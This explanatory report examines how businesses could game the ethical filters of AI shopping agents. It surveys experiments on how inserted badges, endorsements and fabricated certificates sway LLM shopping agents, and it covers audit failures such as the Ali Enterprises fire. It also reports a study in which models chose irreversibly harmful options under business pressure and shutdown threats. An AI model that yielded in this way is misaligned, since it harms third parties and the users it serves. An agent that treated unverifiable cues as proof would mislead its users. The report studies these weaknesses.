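# How businesses can game the ethical filters of AI shopping agents

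## What is an ethical filter in a shopping agent, and why would a firm game it?

An AI shopping agent searches for, compares or buys products for a user. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Besides a low price and quick delivery, some users want coffee whose growers earned a decent income, eggs from hens that lived outdoors, or a jacket from a factory with safe working conditions. An ethical filter is the rule or judgement an agent uses to exclude or rank products according to firms' behaviour.

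The agent never observes a firm's conduct, meaning what the firm actually does, such as the wages it pays or the emissions it causes. It relies on signals, meaning anything it can read as evidence of conduct, such as a certificate, a company report, a product description or a news story. Gaming the filter means improving these signals without improving the conduct behind them. A firm can do this with most signals, for example by rewriting a product description without paying growers any more.

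### What shopping agents do at the end of 2026

ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping all recommend products. Meta's agent, Muse, gets further toward a purchase. The marketing trade publication Digiday reports in its survey *In Graphic Detail* that HUMAN Security, which sells bot-management tools, began tracking Muse on September 22 and logged 5.6 million requests from it in under two days. About 84% of those requests were for product pages or search results. In a recent sample, Muse reached the checkout 25% more often than its rivals. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs an agent, and it may be a retailer. According to IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), Salesforce, which sells agent software to retailers, estimated that one in three retailers would have a shopping agent on their own site in the week of Black Friday.

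People use these tools for research far more than for buying. In KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*, Caila Schwartz of Salesforce said that one in five shoppers begin their search in an AI tool, while about 8% have ever let an agent buy for them. Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of online sales worldwide that week, 21% of the total, but that figure includes much more than purchases completed by agents. IT Masters Mag notes that the estimate also rests partly on market assumptions.

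Adobe's figures are firmer, but they count only people who click a link in an AI tool and land on a shop's site. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that such visits to US retailers grew 91% in a year. Each visit brought in 103% more revenue than a visit from elsewhere, up from 35% more on the same day in 2025. People who ask a chatbot for a product may already be close to buying, which may explain part of the difference.

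For now, an ethical filter would mainly affect which products the agent shortlists. A person still makes the purchase, but chooses from that shortlist and has little reason to think about the products the agent dropped.

### One request, from question to purchase

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to "buy coffee from a firm that pays growers fairly". *From Query to Conscience* (Van der Sluis, Azzopardi and Meier, 2025), a paper on search tools for responsible shoppers, uses a standard model of buying in which people recognise a need, search for information, evaluate the alternatives, purchase, and look back on whether the purchase was worth it. The agent takes over the search, evaluation and purchase, and leaves the first and last steps to the user.

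The agent's ethical judgement starts before it searches, when it interprets the word "fairly". A fair price might be one above the world market price, one that covers the cost of growing the beans, or one that leaves a family enough to live on. The user has not said which, so the agent must ask or choose one.

The agent then retrieves candidates by querying a search engine, a product catalogue or a shop. The wording of the query favours some firms. A search for "fair trade coffee" will tend to return roasters that use the phrase, whatever they pay their growers. Commercial arrangements also affect which products appear. Digiday reports that when the marketing company Jellyfish compared the toys that three assistants recommended, nearly every brand that Alexa for Shopping showed came from Amazon's own store, while ChatGPT recommended 24 retailers and AI Mode 37. Amazon also blocks some outside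 agents from its site, according to *How do you sell to an AI shopper?*, a New York Times report carried by The Business Times. If the same is true of coffee, a scrupulous roaster can drop out at this step because of where it sells.

Then the agent reads the claims. It might find a certificate on one coffee, a paragraph about "long-term partnerships with farmers" on another, a newspaper story about a third, and nothing on a fourth. From this it has to estimate what each firm pays. Most of the ethical judgement lies in deciding what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it, such as whether an outside auditor's mark outweighs a firm's own figures or whether a story from 2019 still matters.

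The agent uses those views to decide which firms to exclude, and it can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes a firm whose conduct fails the standard, and a false rejection excludes one whose conduct meets it. Which errors the agent makes depends largely on how it treats the roaster it has no information about. If it rejects such firms, every firm has to publish something about its growers, including small ones that pay well but have never written about it. If it accepts them, the filter catches only firms with bad press or clumsy claims.

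The agent then ranks the remaining options by price, reviews and delivery time, and may count ethics again as one weight among several. If ethics is a pass-or-fail threshold, a firm that wants to look good only has to meet it and gains nothing by going further, whereas if ethics is a weight, every improvement in the signal may raise the firm's rank slightly. Finally, the agent shows its list or pays for the coffee. It makes no ethical judgement at that point, and nothing in the transaction will reveal an earlier mistake.

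A working system may not separate these steps. A language model can read twenty pages and produce three names in one pass, without showing the exclusion and the ranking separately. The steps are still useful for locating where a firm might intervene.

### Where the filter comes from

The user in the coffee example wrote the filter into the request. A filter can also be a default set by the agent provider or a leaning the model picked up in training. One recommendation may well combine all three.

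In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) treat the relation between user and agent as a principal-agent problem, in which one party decides for another with imperfect information and perhaps different aims. In their account, the agent cannot see directly what the user wants, so it infers this from the prompt, the conversation so far, past behaviour and any demographic details it has. Even when the user gives an explicit instruction, the agent can fail to follow it. They cite work in which models told to act as a person with given preferences did not always comply, especially when the preferences were uncommon. That work was not about ethical shopping, but it suggests that a user with an unusual concern may get something closer to what the average user wants.

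A provider's default would apply to everyone who had not asked for something else. A provider might tell its agent to leave out firms recently convicted of forced labour, or to prefer certified products when prices are close. No such rule could suit all users. Van der Sluis and colleagues cite a survey of 364 consumers in Portugal in which 31% were mainly concerned with labour and human rights, 23% with the environment and 17% with animals, while 27% cared about all three.

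Learned leanings are harder to identify because nobody wrote them. A language model learns from a huge body of text and then from further training in which developers favour some answers over others. This could leave it with a tendency to trust familiar certificates, small producers, or firms that write in a certain tone. Reusens and colleagues list such initial preferences, along with the user's wishes, among the factors that determine the purchase, but their paper is conceptual and contains no measurements.

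A filter's origin affects how a firm can game it. Users word their instructions in many ways, so a firm has to guess the common ones. A provider's default is a single rule that affects many sales, so it is worth studying even if the provider keeps it secret. A firm can discover a model's own leanings only by trial and error, changing a product page and checking whether the recommendations change.

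### Why the agent must rely on signals

Economists sort the qualities of goods by when a buyer can check them. A buyer can see the price and weight of a bag of coffee before the purchase and judge its taste afterward. What the grower earned is a credence attribute, a quality that the buyer cannot check even after using the product. Buyers who dislike the taste can switch to another coffee, but they cannot tell from drinking it whether the grower was badly paid. Most of what ethical shoppers care about is of this kind, so reviewing a purchase afterward does little to correct errors.

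The seller usually knows much more than the buyer. Van der Sluis and colleagues argue that sellers have reason to preserve this information asymmetry, since producers have incentives to greenwash and to avoid being open about how they make things. Labels such as Fair Trade are one proposed remedy. Van der Sluis and Azzopardi (2025) note that the facts behind the labels are often unavailable or hidden among less pertinent ones, and that a thorough search takes more time and effort than most people will give. In *Search Changes Consumers' Minds*, they asked 308 shoppers to spend about ten minutes looking up one ethical aspect of a product they were in the middle of buying.

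An agent removes much of the effort, since it can read in seconds supply-chain information that would take a person an evening. But it reads the same kind of material a person would. It cannot visit the drying yard or inspect the roaster's accounts, and it cannot find out what the growers earned if nobody has published the figure. Much of what it does find will have come from the firm.

### Gaming and honest description

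Greenwashing, in the narrow sense, means making a firm or product look better for the environment than it is. Many writers use the word more broadly, and van der Sluis and Azzopardi apply it to any product that sellers falsely market as ethical. Generative-engine optimization (GEO) means shaping content so that AI systems cite, favour or recommend it, much as search-engine optimization aims for a high place in Google's results. Honest firms can use GEO as readily as dishonest ones.

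Gaming is improving the signal without a matching improvement in conduct. A firm that improves its signal only to reflect good conduct already in place is not gaming, even though its conduct hasn't changed. For example, a roaster that has paid growers well for years without mentioning it might publish its prices in a form that agents can read. This corrects a false rejection, and both the user and the growers are better off. If a roaster that pays the lowest price it can get publishes the same text, it produces a false acceptance.

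A firm can game an ethical filter without saying anything false. A coffee roaster might pay a generous price for 5% of its beans and fill its website with accurate stories about those farms. An agent that read them all might conclude that the firm generally pays its growers well. This is gaming because the stories make the firm look better than its conduct justifies. An agent can't easily tell such a firm from one that does pay its growers well, because it doesn't know how either firm actually behaves.

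### What passing the filter is worth

A firm has reason to game an ethical filter only if the filter affects sales. Until now, ethical information has often had little effect on them. Van der Sluis and colleagues asked 601 people about a recent purchase of at least $100. The most ethically minded group, 27% of the sample, considered social and environmental aspects in 42% of cases, and when they considered one, they searched for information on it 63% of the time. They therefore searched in about 27% of all cases, compared with a little over 2% for the least ethically minded group. An agent with a standing instruction to check this information could do so every time, and a signal that few people used to look up would then factor into every purchase.

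In an invented example, a roaster sells 100,000 bags a year. Fair pay for its growers would cost an extra 50 cents a bag, or $50,000, and good text for agents costs $15,000 whether or not it is true. Passing the filter would bring in $80,000 of extra profit before these costs. If the roaster raises its growers' pay and describes it, it gains $15,000. If it only writes the text, it gains $65,000, less the expected cost of exposure. If exposure would cost $200,000, gaming the filter is more profitable than paying fairly as long as the yearly chance of exposure is below one in four. The cost of fair pay also grows with every bag sold, while the text costs about the same at any volume.

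RTA Store, a family-owned online seller of cabinets, paid the San Francisco startup New Generation $15,000 after the store stopped appearing in language models' recommendations, The Business Times reports. The work was honest. New Generation changed the site's code, added an AI widget for questions and wrote extensive detail about each product. Caelean Barnes, who runs a similar firm called Gauge, advises clients to publish factual text with lots of statistics because agents prefer it. Another startup, Limy, works on the numerical representations that AI systems use to match requests to pages, and identifies the prompts that lead to the most purchases. But Toby Coulthard, founder of the marketing platform Jacquard, thinks that the models change faster than anyone can learn to game them and that a given trick may last two months.

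Larger companies are spending too. Dentsu Creative, part of the advertising group Dentsu, surveyed 1,950 senior marketers in 14 countries in April 2026 for its annual report on marketing chiefs, *Making It Real*. According to Digiday, 59% were optimizing their content for AI-enabled search, which tied as the most common innovation strategy already in use, and half were investing in agentic commerce, or shopping through agents. MAM's *Dentsu Creative* (2026), a Czech trade report on the same survey, adds that 78% agreed that too much optimization for algorithms can make brands sound interchangeable. Kantar's yearly study of more than 800 senior marketers and 23,000 consumers also found that marketers are quickly raising their investment in AI assistants, while consumers remain wary of the assistants' recommendations (Kitson, 2026, *Global report shows marketers ready to spend big on visibility*).

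Marketers reported these figures themselves, to companies that advise marketers. The figures cover visibility in general and don't separate ethical claims from claims about price or quality. But a firm that already pays someone to write for agents can add a page about its growers at very little extra cost.

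## What makes an AI agent judge a product or a firm to be ethical?

Publishing a page about its growers helps a business only if agents respond to it. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, by giving an agent two similar products and changing only an eco-label, a fair-trade mark or a user's instruction to boycott a firm. But researchers have run such tests with badges, expert endorsements and best-seller claims, which resemble ethical signals because they are short statements next to a product that the agent usually can't check. Other researchers have measured how much weight models give to animals or the environment. Together, these studies allow an informed guess about ethical filters.

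### Badges and endorsements

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. An AI agent sees a page of eight products, such as toothpastes or washing machines, and picks one for a shopper who has given no particular requirements. For each type of product, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly attached three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a low-stock notice. Because good and bad products were equally likely to get a tag, any difference in sales between tagged and untagged products comes from the tag itself.

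Overall Pick had by far the largest effect of the three. It raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Sponsored tag lowered that chance from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, and the scarcity notice either had no measurable effect or lowered it slightly.

These figures come from a conditional logit, a standard model of choice that gives each product a score and makes the chance of choosing it proportional to *e* raised to that score. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick tag adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 2.9. The model also subtracts 1.62 times the logarithm of the product's price. A seller with the tag could therefore multiply its price by *e*^(1.06/1.62), an increase of about 92%, and the product would be as likely to be chosen as it was at the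 original price without the tag. The increase is 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Agents thus seem to distinguish a platform's endorsement from a placement that the seller paid for. If they do the same with ethical claims, they would give an outside body's certificate more weight than a firm's praise of itself, as most users would want. But the agents had no way to check what the Overall Pick label was based on, and they followed it even though the researchers had assigned it at random.

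Product descriptions also affected the agents' choices, though less reliably. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of the cases, but GPT-4.1 chose one mousepad 21.8 percentage points more often.

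*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials. The agent compares two product pages in a test shop and puts one product in the cart. A program called ABxLab changes the pages before the agent sees them, adding a sentence below one product's title, such as a claim that the product is a best seller. On average, the most effective sentence named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site. It influenced agents more than a two-for-one offer did.

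The effect of these sentences depended heavily on how else the products differed. With GPT-5, the sentences raised the chance of selection by 13 percentage points when the products differed in rating and price, and by 53 points when both were equal. Cherep and colleagues gave some of the same choices to 30 people and conclude that agents are more easily swayed. The evidence for this is strong for star ratings but mixed for the inserted sentences. People saw only the pairs with their original ratings and prices. On those pairs, the sentences shifted people's choices by 9.9 points and had a smaller effect on nine of the 17 models.

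A description of the user changed the results much more. When Cherep and colleagues added that the user highly values expert recommendations, the six models in this part of the study chose the product with an inserted endorsement almost every time, largely regardless of price and rating. When the user was described as distrusting experts, the endorsement had almost no effect.

This is the closest the shopping experiments come to an ethical instruction. If "buy from a firm that pays growers fairly" works the same way, whatever the agent accepts as evidence of fair pay could outweigh nearly everything else on the page, including the price. Firms would then profit most from misleading the users who care most about growers.

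### What a cue is worth in money

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures the strength of a cue, such as a badge, in money, using a method called price-equivalent auditing. How often an agent chooses a product with a badge is a poor measure of the badge's strength, because if two products are otherwise identical, even a trivial advantage may decide the choice every time.

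The method starts with two products, say headphones, that have the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. The researchers add a sentence to one description and ask a model which product it would recommend. They then raise the price of the product with the sentence, by 2% at first and eventually by 26%, and ask 24 times at each price for each of six pairs. Models tend to pick the product listed first, so the researchers also swap the order and switch which product carries the sentence. As the price goes up, the model recommends that product less often. The price-equivalent is the smallest premium at which the model picks it in half the trials or fewer.

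When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue in at least 95% of trials for each of six cues, but the cues' price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A cue that is chosen less often at equal prices can even have a higher price-equivalent. In 95% of trials, GPT-4o chose the product that was nearly out of stock, but it stopped preferring that product at a premium of 1.6%. It preferred "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" in only 72% of trials, but that preference held up to a premium of 22.3%, even though the two sentences give the same information.

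The table gives the price-equivalents that Buecheler and colleagues found for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
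| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

Vague praise was worth almost nothing, while citing a relevant expert or a large number, such as 10,000 customers, could be worth a fifth of the price. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth about 2% of the price to GPT-4o, and one from suitable experts about 22%. By analogy, a roaster might gain more from stating what it pays per pound than from saying that it cares about farmers, and an organic label might not help it much if the user asked about wages. Favouring specific figures would be sensible if agents could tell which were true, but in this test the model could not check whether the 10,000 customers existed.

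A price-equivalent depends on both how strongly the cue affects the model's choice and how sensitive the model is to price. Claude Sonnet's numbers are low because it reacts so strongly to price, not because it ignored the sentences. It usually chose the product with the expert recommendation when prices were equal, but a small premium was enough to change its choice. Amazon's Nova Micro had the opposite tendency, and kept recommending some products at more than double the price.

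Suppose a fair-pay claim swayed an agent as much as the 10,000-customer sentence sways GPT-4o. The roaster in the earlier example could then charge $11.29 a bag against a rival's $10, and the agent would still choose its coffee half the time. Fair pay costs 50 cents a bag, so an honest roaster would keep 79 cents of the extra $1.29, while a dishonest one would keep all of it.

It is unknown whether ethical claims are worth close to that much. Buecheler and colleagues tested only headphones and coffee machines, with six product pairs in each category and a single wording for most cues. They consider the ranking of the cues more reliable than the exact percentages, which shifted by up to eight points when they rephrased the question.

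### Do agents consider ethics when nobody asks them to?

If the user doesn't mention ethics, the agent has to consider it unprompted. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as travel agents. In each of 13 scenarios, a user asks for an exciting experience at a destination without mentioning animals, and the model books one of six to eight options. At least one option exploits animals, such as a bullfight in Seville, and the researchers made it the closest match to the request. An agent choosing at random would avoid such options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse, down to 19% for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

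Scores below chance show that concern for animals rarely outweighed the match to the request. They don't show that the models disregard animals, because a model that only looks for the best match will choose the bullfight. The researchers then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent provider writes, to say that the model worked for a certified ethical travel company that favours what is good for people, animals and places. Every model improved, by between 17 and 77 points. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 94%, while GPT-4.1 reached only 54%. A provider's default instructions can therefore have a large effect even without specifying which options to avoid, though the size of the effect varies by model.

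The models also seemed to avoid activities more often when their harms were widely discussed. Under the neutral prompt, they avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time, although the researchers put both in the same category, captive marine animals. Across the scenarios, avoidance rose with public attention to the activity's welfare problems, measured through Google searches, news articles and Wikipedia (a rank correlation of 0.58). Thirteen scenarios are too few to be conclusive, but if the pattern holds for shopping, an agent relying on its general sense of right and wrong is unlikely to avoid a firm whose bad practices have never made the news.

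A bullfight is also an easy case because the harm is clear from the product's name, whereas a bag of coffee looks the same no matter how much the grower earned.

Models' concern for animals can also be fragile. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had models drive tractors in a farm game, where they could run over an animal without penalty or steer around it, which usually used a little fuel. When the instructions said that the crew's score included its morality, five of six reasoning models had kill rates below 6%. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six had kill rates above 84%. Adding four bullet points about the tractor's operation after the moral instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 4% to 39%, whereas filler text of the same length made no difference.

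A shopping agent's instructions would include many details about payments, deliveries and returns, so an ethical instruction among them may have less effect than its author expects. This is an extrapolation from a game, and models don't behave consistently across the two animal tests. Of the four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel-agent test and worst on the farm test.

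### Green opinions and green choices

Models have leanings on environmental questions, at least when they answer surveys. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models' answers to 17 questions from a German government survey with those of a representative sample of 2,552 adults. Seven questions concern feelings, such as anger at missed climate targets, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether growth has natural limits. Nineteen models scored above the population average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. Still, 22 of the 31 were within one standard deviation of the average.

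When the researchers gave three models different personas, the models' answers changed. A model tended to give less green answers as an economic liberal and greener ones as an employee of an environmental group. The answers often changed even when the user just mentioned a role. When the prompt said "I am a CFO" or something similar, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position moved by an average of 1.9 points on the plane formed by the two ten-point scales, compared with 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 0.7 for GPT-5.2. An agent that knows its user's job or politics might therefore apply a stricter or looser filter than the user wants.

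Survey answers may also be a poor guide to what a model would pay. The models mostly priced a ton of CO2 emissions at €50 to €200, below the German Environment Agency's estimate of €300 for the climate damage. Their answers to such money questions correlated only weakly with their green attitudes. Kunkel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since models handle large numbers badly and may have misunderstood the questions.

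In *Beyond the greenwash*, an October preprint, Northen and Wang (2026) tested whether AI models still make green choices under business pressure. Each model had to choose between an option that benefits people and nature and one that does irreversible harm for a near-term gain. The prompt applied one of six levels of pressure. The lowest was none, and higher levels included business targets and a threat to shut the model down. Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, never chose the harmful option at the two lowest levels, but chose it in 9% and 14% of scenarios at the next two and in 64% and 77% at the highest two. The researchers also tested 21 other models and scored each from 0 (never gave way) to 1 (always gave way). Two models scored 0 and the worst scored 0.93. Most expressed high concern for nature but gave way under pressure.

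These numbers warrant caution, partly because each level had only 22 scenarios with an irreversible option and the researchers ran each test once. When they reran the test on Qwen3-30B with a newer version of the software that runs the model, its overall score fell from 0.25 to 0.20. AI wrote the scenarios to the researchers' specifications. Northen and Wang keep the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents others from judging how realistic they are. They acknowledge a risk of circularity, since Claude models helped with the project and were among those that held up best. The scenarios also concern operational decisions, not purchases.

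Still, a shopping agent could easily face this kind of pressure. A provider that earns a commission might instruct the agent to complete as many sales as possible, and a user might set a budget too low for the ethical options. An agent that filters carefully under a neutral prompt might not do so under either of these conditions.

### The missing experiment

Economists have long used people's choices to infer what they will pay for a feature, and the same method can be applied to language models. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs and calculated what each model would pay for features such as a harbour view or a refundable booking. The amounts rose when the user was a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell for a student on a budget. The researchers could have included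 an eco-label as another feature, but didn't.

Researchers could test ethical signals directly by adapting price-equivalent auditing. They would take pairs of coffees with the same price, rating and description, and add one of five things to one coffee in each pair: a neutral sentence, a vague claim about caring for growers, a specific claim with a price per pound, a real fair-trade mark, or a mark the researchers had invented. If an agent accepted nearly the same premium for the invented mark as for the real one, it would be responding to the appearance of certification, and a firm could satisfy it without any certifier.

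Each signal would appear under four sets of instructions: no mention of ethics, a request for an ethical product, a request for fair pay to growers, and the same fair-pay request with a provider's order to maximise sales. With 1,152 trials per combination, the number Buecheler and colleagues used, each model would need 23,040 trials, about a fifth of the total in their study. A boycott needs a separate test. The user would name a firm to avoid, and one of the coffees would come from a differently named brand that the firm owns. The researchers could check whether the agent detects the link, then raise the price of the alternative until the agent breaks the boycott.

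The experiment described so far would measure only what persuades an agent. To measure its mistakes, the researchers would also need to set what each fictional roaster pays and put that figure somewhere the agent could find it with some effort, such as in an auditor's report on another site. The claim on the product page would be true for half of the roasters and false for the rest. The researchers could then count false acceptances and false rejections, and check whether false claims sway the agent less than true ones. If they don't, a roaster gains no extra favor with the agent by actually paying what it claims.

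The test should also state the same fact in different ways, because wording strongly affects people's choices. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes two experiments with 529 participants in which plainly stating a verified sustainability attribute left choices at chance. Stressing the attribute's good consequences, or saying that other people choose such products, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice. If agents respond in the same way, a firm that behaves well but describes its conduct plainly could lose sales to one with more persuasive copy.

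Researchers would have to repeat the whole exercise as models change. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring products in the bottom row of the page to favouring those in the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release.

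## How can a firm obtain a certificate without the conduct behind it?

Certificates seem made for buyers that cannot visit a farm or factory themselves. A standard owner writes down what a firm must do, and an accreditation body decides who may inspect firms against that standard. An auditor, also called a certification body, inspects the firm and issues a certificate. The firm then prints a mark on its packaging or website, and shoppers usually see only that mark.

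The firm usually chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this arrangement as common to markets from timber and food safety to carbon offsets. It creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor.

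In theory, certificates work because bad sellers can't get them. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in a mathematical model of an online market. In the model, a good seller gets certified if the certificate adds at least as much to the item's earnings as it costs. Suppose buyers would pay an extra $1 for a bag of coffee if they were sure that the growers earned a fair income, and an extra 40 cents if the bag had no certificate. An honest roaster would then pay up to 60 cents a bag for certification, while a dishonest one would never apply because it would fail.

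Suppose a dishonest roaster passes with probability q. Applying raises its expected income by 60q cents a bag, so if the certificate costs 10 cents a bag, the roaster breaks even with a one-in-six chance of passing. This assumes that buyers keep trusting the mark, which an agent might do long after people had become suspicious.

### Doing without an auditor

The cheapest option is for a firm to design its own mark. A roaster could draw a green seal with the words "Grower Promise" and write the standard itself. The promise might even be true. In the same model, buyers can believe a seller's own claim as long as its reputation is worth more than what it would gain by deceiving them. When the gain is larger, some dishonest sellers make the claim too, so buyers can only partly believe it. An unknown firm is therefore most tempted to invent a seal, because it has little reputation to lose.

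A person might notice that the seal's website belongs to the roaster. An agent could too, but the data it reads may not help. Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to machines. Its *Certification* entry says that certificates are typically issued by an independent body, but the issuer field accepts any organization, so a roaster could enter its own name. In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, unnamed "audio experts" were enough to sway GPT-4o. Certificates weren't among the main cues in that study, so whether a "Grower Promise" would sway an agent as easily is a guess.

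### Choosing a lenient auditor

A firm that wants an outsider's name on its certificate can look for an auditor who is easy to satisfy. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some of the more polluting factories must submit a yearly audit by a private firm they hire themselves. An audit firm could inspect the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type. At those prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the samples they reported.

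Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a different auditing system for 2009 and 2010. They chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, with amounts ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

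Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 84.5% of those plants' readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 55.7% were. On balance, the auditors had hidden about two thirds of the violations. For particles from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass without attracting attention. In the earlier example, if a dishonest roaster had the same chance of passing as a reading over the limit, a certificate would be worth up to 39 cents a bag to it.

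Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together and can't say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when they began paying for accuracy.

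Plants under the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings are genuine. Plants had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. A private label can only withdraw its mark, which would worry a firm less unless the mark brought in a lot of sales.

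The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and many stayed above the limit, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Yet auditors under the new system reported compliance about 15 percentage points less often than those under the old one. An agent that preferred plants with clean audits would have favoured those that hired their own auditors, even though those plants polluted more. A firm that chooses a strict label over a lenient one could be at the same disadvantage if the agent treats the two labels as equal.

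### Preparing for the visit

Even a careful auditor sees a factory only on the day of the visit. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming, and Duflo and colleagues note that the plants could have run their pollution controls only for the visit. An audit visit can miss a great deal, as the case of a garment factory in Pakistan shows.

Ali Enterprises, in Karachi, made clothes mostly for the German discount retailer KiK. On August 20, 2012, the factory received a certificate under SA8000, a standard that covers nine areas including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages. On September 11, a fire there killed more than 250 people. A federal report found no fire alarms and two permanently locked exits on the second floor, according to the *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* by the garment workers' rights group Clean Clothes Campaign. A wooden mezzanine that the owners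 had built illegally burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, created the SA8000 standard, and a related organization, SAAS, accredited the auditors, including the Italian company RINA, which issued the factory's certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA never visited the factory and left the inspection to another company, RI&CA, which SAAS had not accredited and which approved an unusually high share of factories in Pakistan. Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reports that SAI got much of its financing from corporations.

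Survivors said they had to lie to auditors about working conditions or lose their jobs. Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on days when auditors came. RINA disputes that the audit was faulty. It says the factory met the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions then changed substantially.

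The certificate would have misled a buyer under either account. It was wrong from the start if the survivors are right, and within three weeks of being issued if RINA is right. Even in RINA's account, an agent that accepted only recent certificates would still have approved the factory. Other records might have raised doubts. The police estimated that 1,293 workers were in the building when the fire broke out, but the factory had registered only 268 employees with the provincial social security institution.

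SAI and SAAS said RINA alone was responsible for the decision to certify, while RINA blamed the government for not following up on inspections. SAAS later stopped auditors from subcontracting in Pakistan. In 2018, survivors' and labour groups complained to the Italian body that handles cases under OECD guidelines for multinational companies. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

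A Karachi court concluded in 2020 that the fire was arson and sentenced two men to death. Clean Clothes Campaign objects in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* that the court overlooked the conditions in the factory. Even if arson started the fire, it doesn't explain why workers couldn't get out.

### One mark for a large company

Some certificates cover a whole company, so a single mark represents everything from its wages to its suppliers' farms. The best known is B Corp, which the nonprofit B Lab awards to firms with a social purpose. More than 9,600 firms hold it, according to BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*. Under the standard in force until recently, a firm needed 80 points to qualify, and one that just qualified could display the same mark as one that scored far higher. The soap company Dr. Bronner's, for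 example, says it scored 206.7, the highest of any firm, according to ASI Central's *Dr. Bronner's Drops B Corp Certification, Sparking Debate* (2025).

In February 2025, Dr. Bronner's announced that it would leave the B Corp program, accusing B Lab of failing to protect the certificate from companies that use it to look more ethical than they are (Dr. Bronner's, 2025). Its main concern was large multinationals. *B Corps*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, notes that some people questioned the decision to certify Nestlé's coffee brand Nespresso in 2022. The certificate does not cover Nestlé's other brands, but a shopper or an agent that connects Nespresso with Nestlé might rate the whole group more highly.

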